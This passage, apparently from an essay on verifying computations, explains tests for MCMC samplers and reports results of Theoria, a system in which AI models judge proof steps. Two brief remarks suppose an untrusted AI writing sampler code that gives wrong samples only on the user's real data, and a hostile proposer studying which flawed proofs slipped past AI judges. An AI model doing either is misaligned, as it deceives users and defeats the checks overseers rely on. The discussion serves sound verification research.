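If the sampler leaves the posterior unchanged, both methods produce pairs with the same distribution. A bug in the sampler introduces an error that carries into each new dataset and then into the next update, so a small error can grow.

Suppose the hidden value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data are one measurement x with noise variance 1/99. The posterior then has mean 0.99x and variance 0.01. Now suppose a programmer types 0.995 instead of 0.99. After one update, the variance of the hidden value is about 1.01 instead of 1, a difference that is easy to miss. After several hundred cycles of the second method, the variance is about 2, and even a crude comparison reveals the bug. The test does not show where the bug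 is, so *Testing MCMC code* (2014) recommends testing each component separately first.

*Simulation-based calibration* checks the sampler's output on many simulated datasets. *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) explains that it relies on the same fact as bidirectional Monte Carlo, that the hidden value used to simulate each dataset is an exact draw from the posterior. Suppose the sampler returns nine independent draws for each dataset. When we sort the hidden value in with these draws, it should be equally likely to take any of the ten positions. If it comes first or last too often, the sampler's draws are too tightly clustered. Draws from a Markov chain depend on one another, so testers usually keep only widely spaced ones.

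Both tests can miss a sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior. Such a sampler puts the true value in each of the ten positions equally often. It also passes Geweke's test if the tester looks only at pairs whose data have just been redrawn. The tester can detect the problem by comparing how well the true value and the sampler's draws explain the data, because the true value will usually do so better.

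Tests of this type have exposed errors in published algorithms. *An MCMC hypothesis test to check a claimed sampler* (2025) examined a method from 2013 for sampling the G-Wishart distribution, which statisticians use to model how variables depend on one another. The method does not sample that distribution. The errors seem reasonably small, but it is hard to know how much they affect a longer calculation that uses the method as one step. *A note on simulation methods for the Dirichlet-Laplace prior* (2025) used a variation of Geweke's test to show that another sampling algorithm does not draw from its intended distribution.

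These tests work well for accidental errors. If an untrusted network wrote the sampler, it could include code that produces wrong samples only on the user's real data, and simulated datasets would never trigger it. The user would need a proof that the code is correct. Errors in samplers are also harder to undo than errors in proof checkers. After a kernel is repaired, anyone can use it to recheck old proofs and discard those that fail. Old samples don't contain the evidence needed for such a check, so the user generally has to repeat the calculation.

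### AI models as deciders

Most questions have no formal statement for a kernel to check, so some developers use AI models as deciders. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, described a system in which one model proposes an answer and another rewrites it as a series of states that list what is known so far. Each change between states must rest on a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other models check each change, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to.

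Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics. It certified 105 of 185 answers, and 96 of those 105 (91.4%) matched the answer key. The proposer was right on 83.8% of all 185, so the error rate among certified answers was roughly half the overall rate. But a single AI model that scored each answer as a whole did just as well. Of the 105 answers that such a judge rated highest, 97 were correct with one model and 98 with another.

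The step-by-step format did help, catching 94.7% of 95 deliberately flawed proofs, compared with 83.2% for a judge that read the whole proof at once. The difference was largest for hidden assumptions. A hostile proposer could still study the few flawed proofs that passed and write more like them.

The judges' errors also overlapped. The two models that scored whole answers made 8 and 7 errors on the 185 questions. If the errors were independent, we would expect about 0.3 in common, but there were 4. Difficult questions and mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the overlap. Whatever the cause, multiplying the judges' error rates would underestimate how often both were wrong, even though nobody was trying to fool them.

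A correct answer can also rest on bad reasoning. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) ran the same system with smaller, openly available models on graduate-level science questions. It gave an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of its certified answers matched the answer key. When outside AI models examined the reasoning without seeing the key, they accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of it. The outside models can be wrong too, and no human expert checked their judgments.

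Theoria's refusals are also hard to interpret. In a diagnostic run of 100 questions, 88 ran to completion. In 52 of those, the system failed to write the argument in the required form, so no judge saw it. A refusal therefore often gives no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

Gupta and colleagues state that certification does not guarantee soundness as a kernel does. The results give a user some reason to prefer certified answers when the questions and models resemble those in the tests, but they set no limit on what a hostile proposer could get accepted. Gupta and colleagues suggest translating some of the problems into Lean, so that a kernel could independently check the AI judges. Someone would still have to confirm that each translation matches the original problem.
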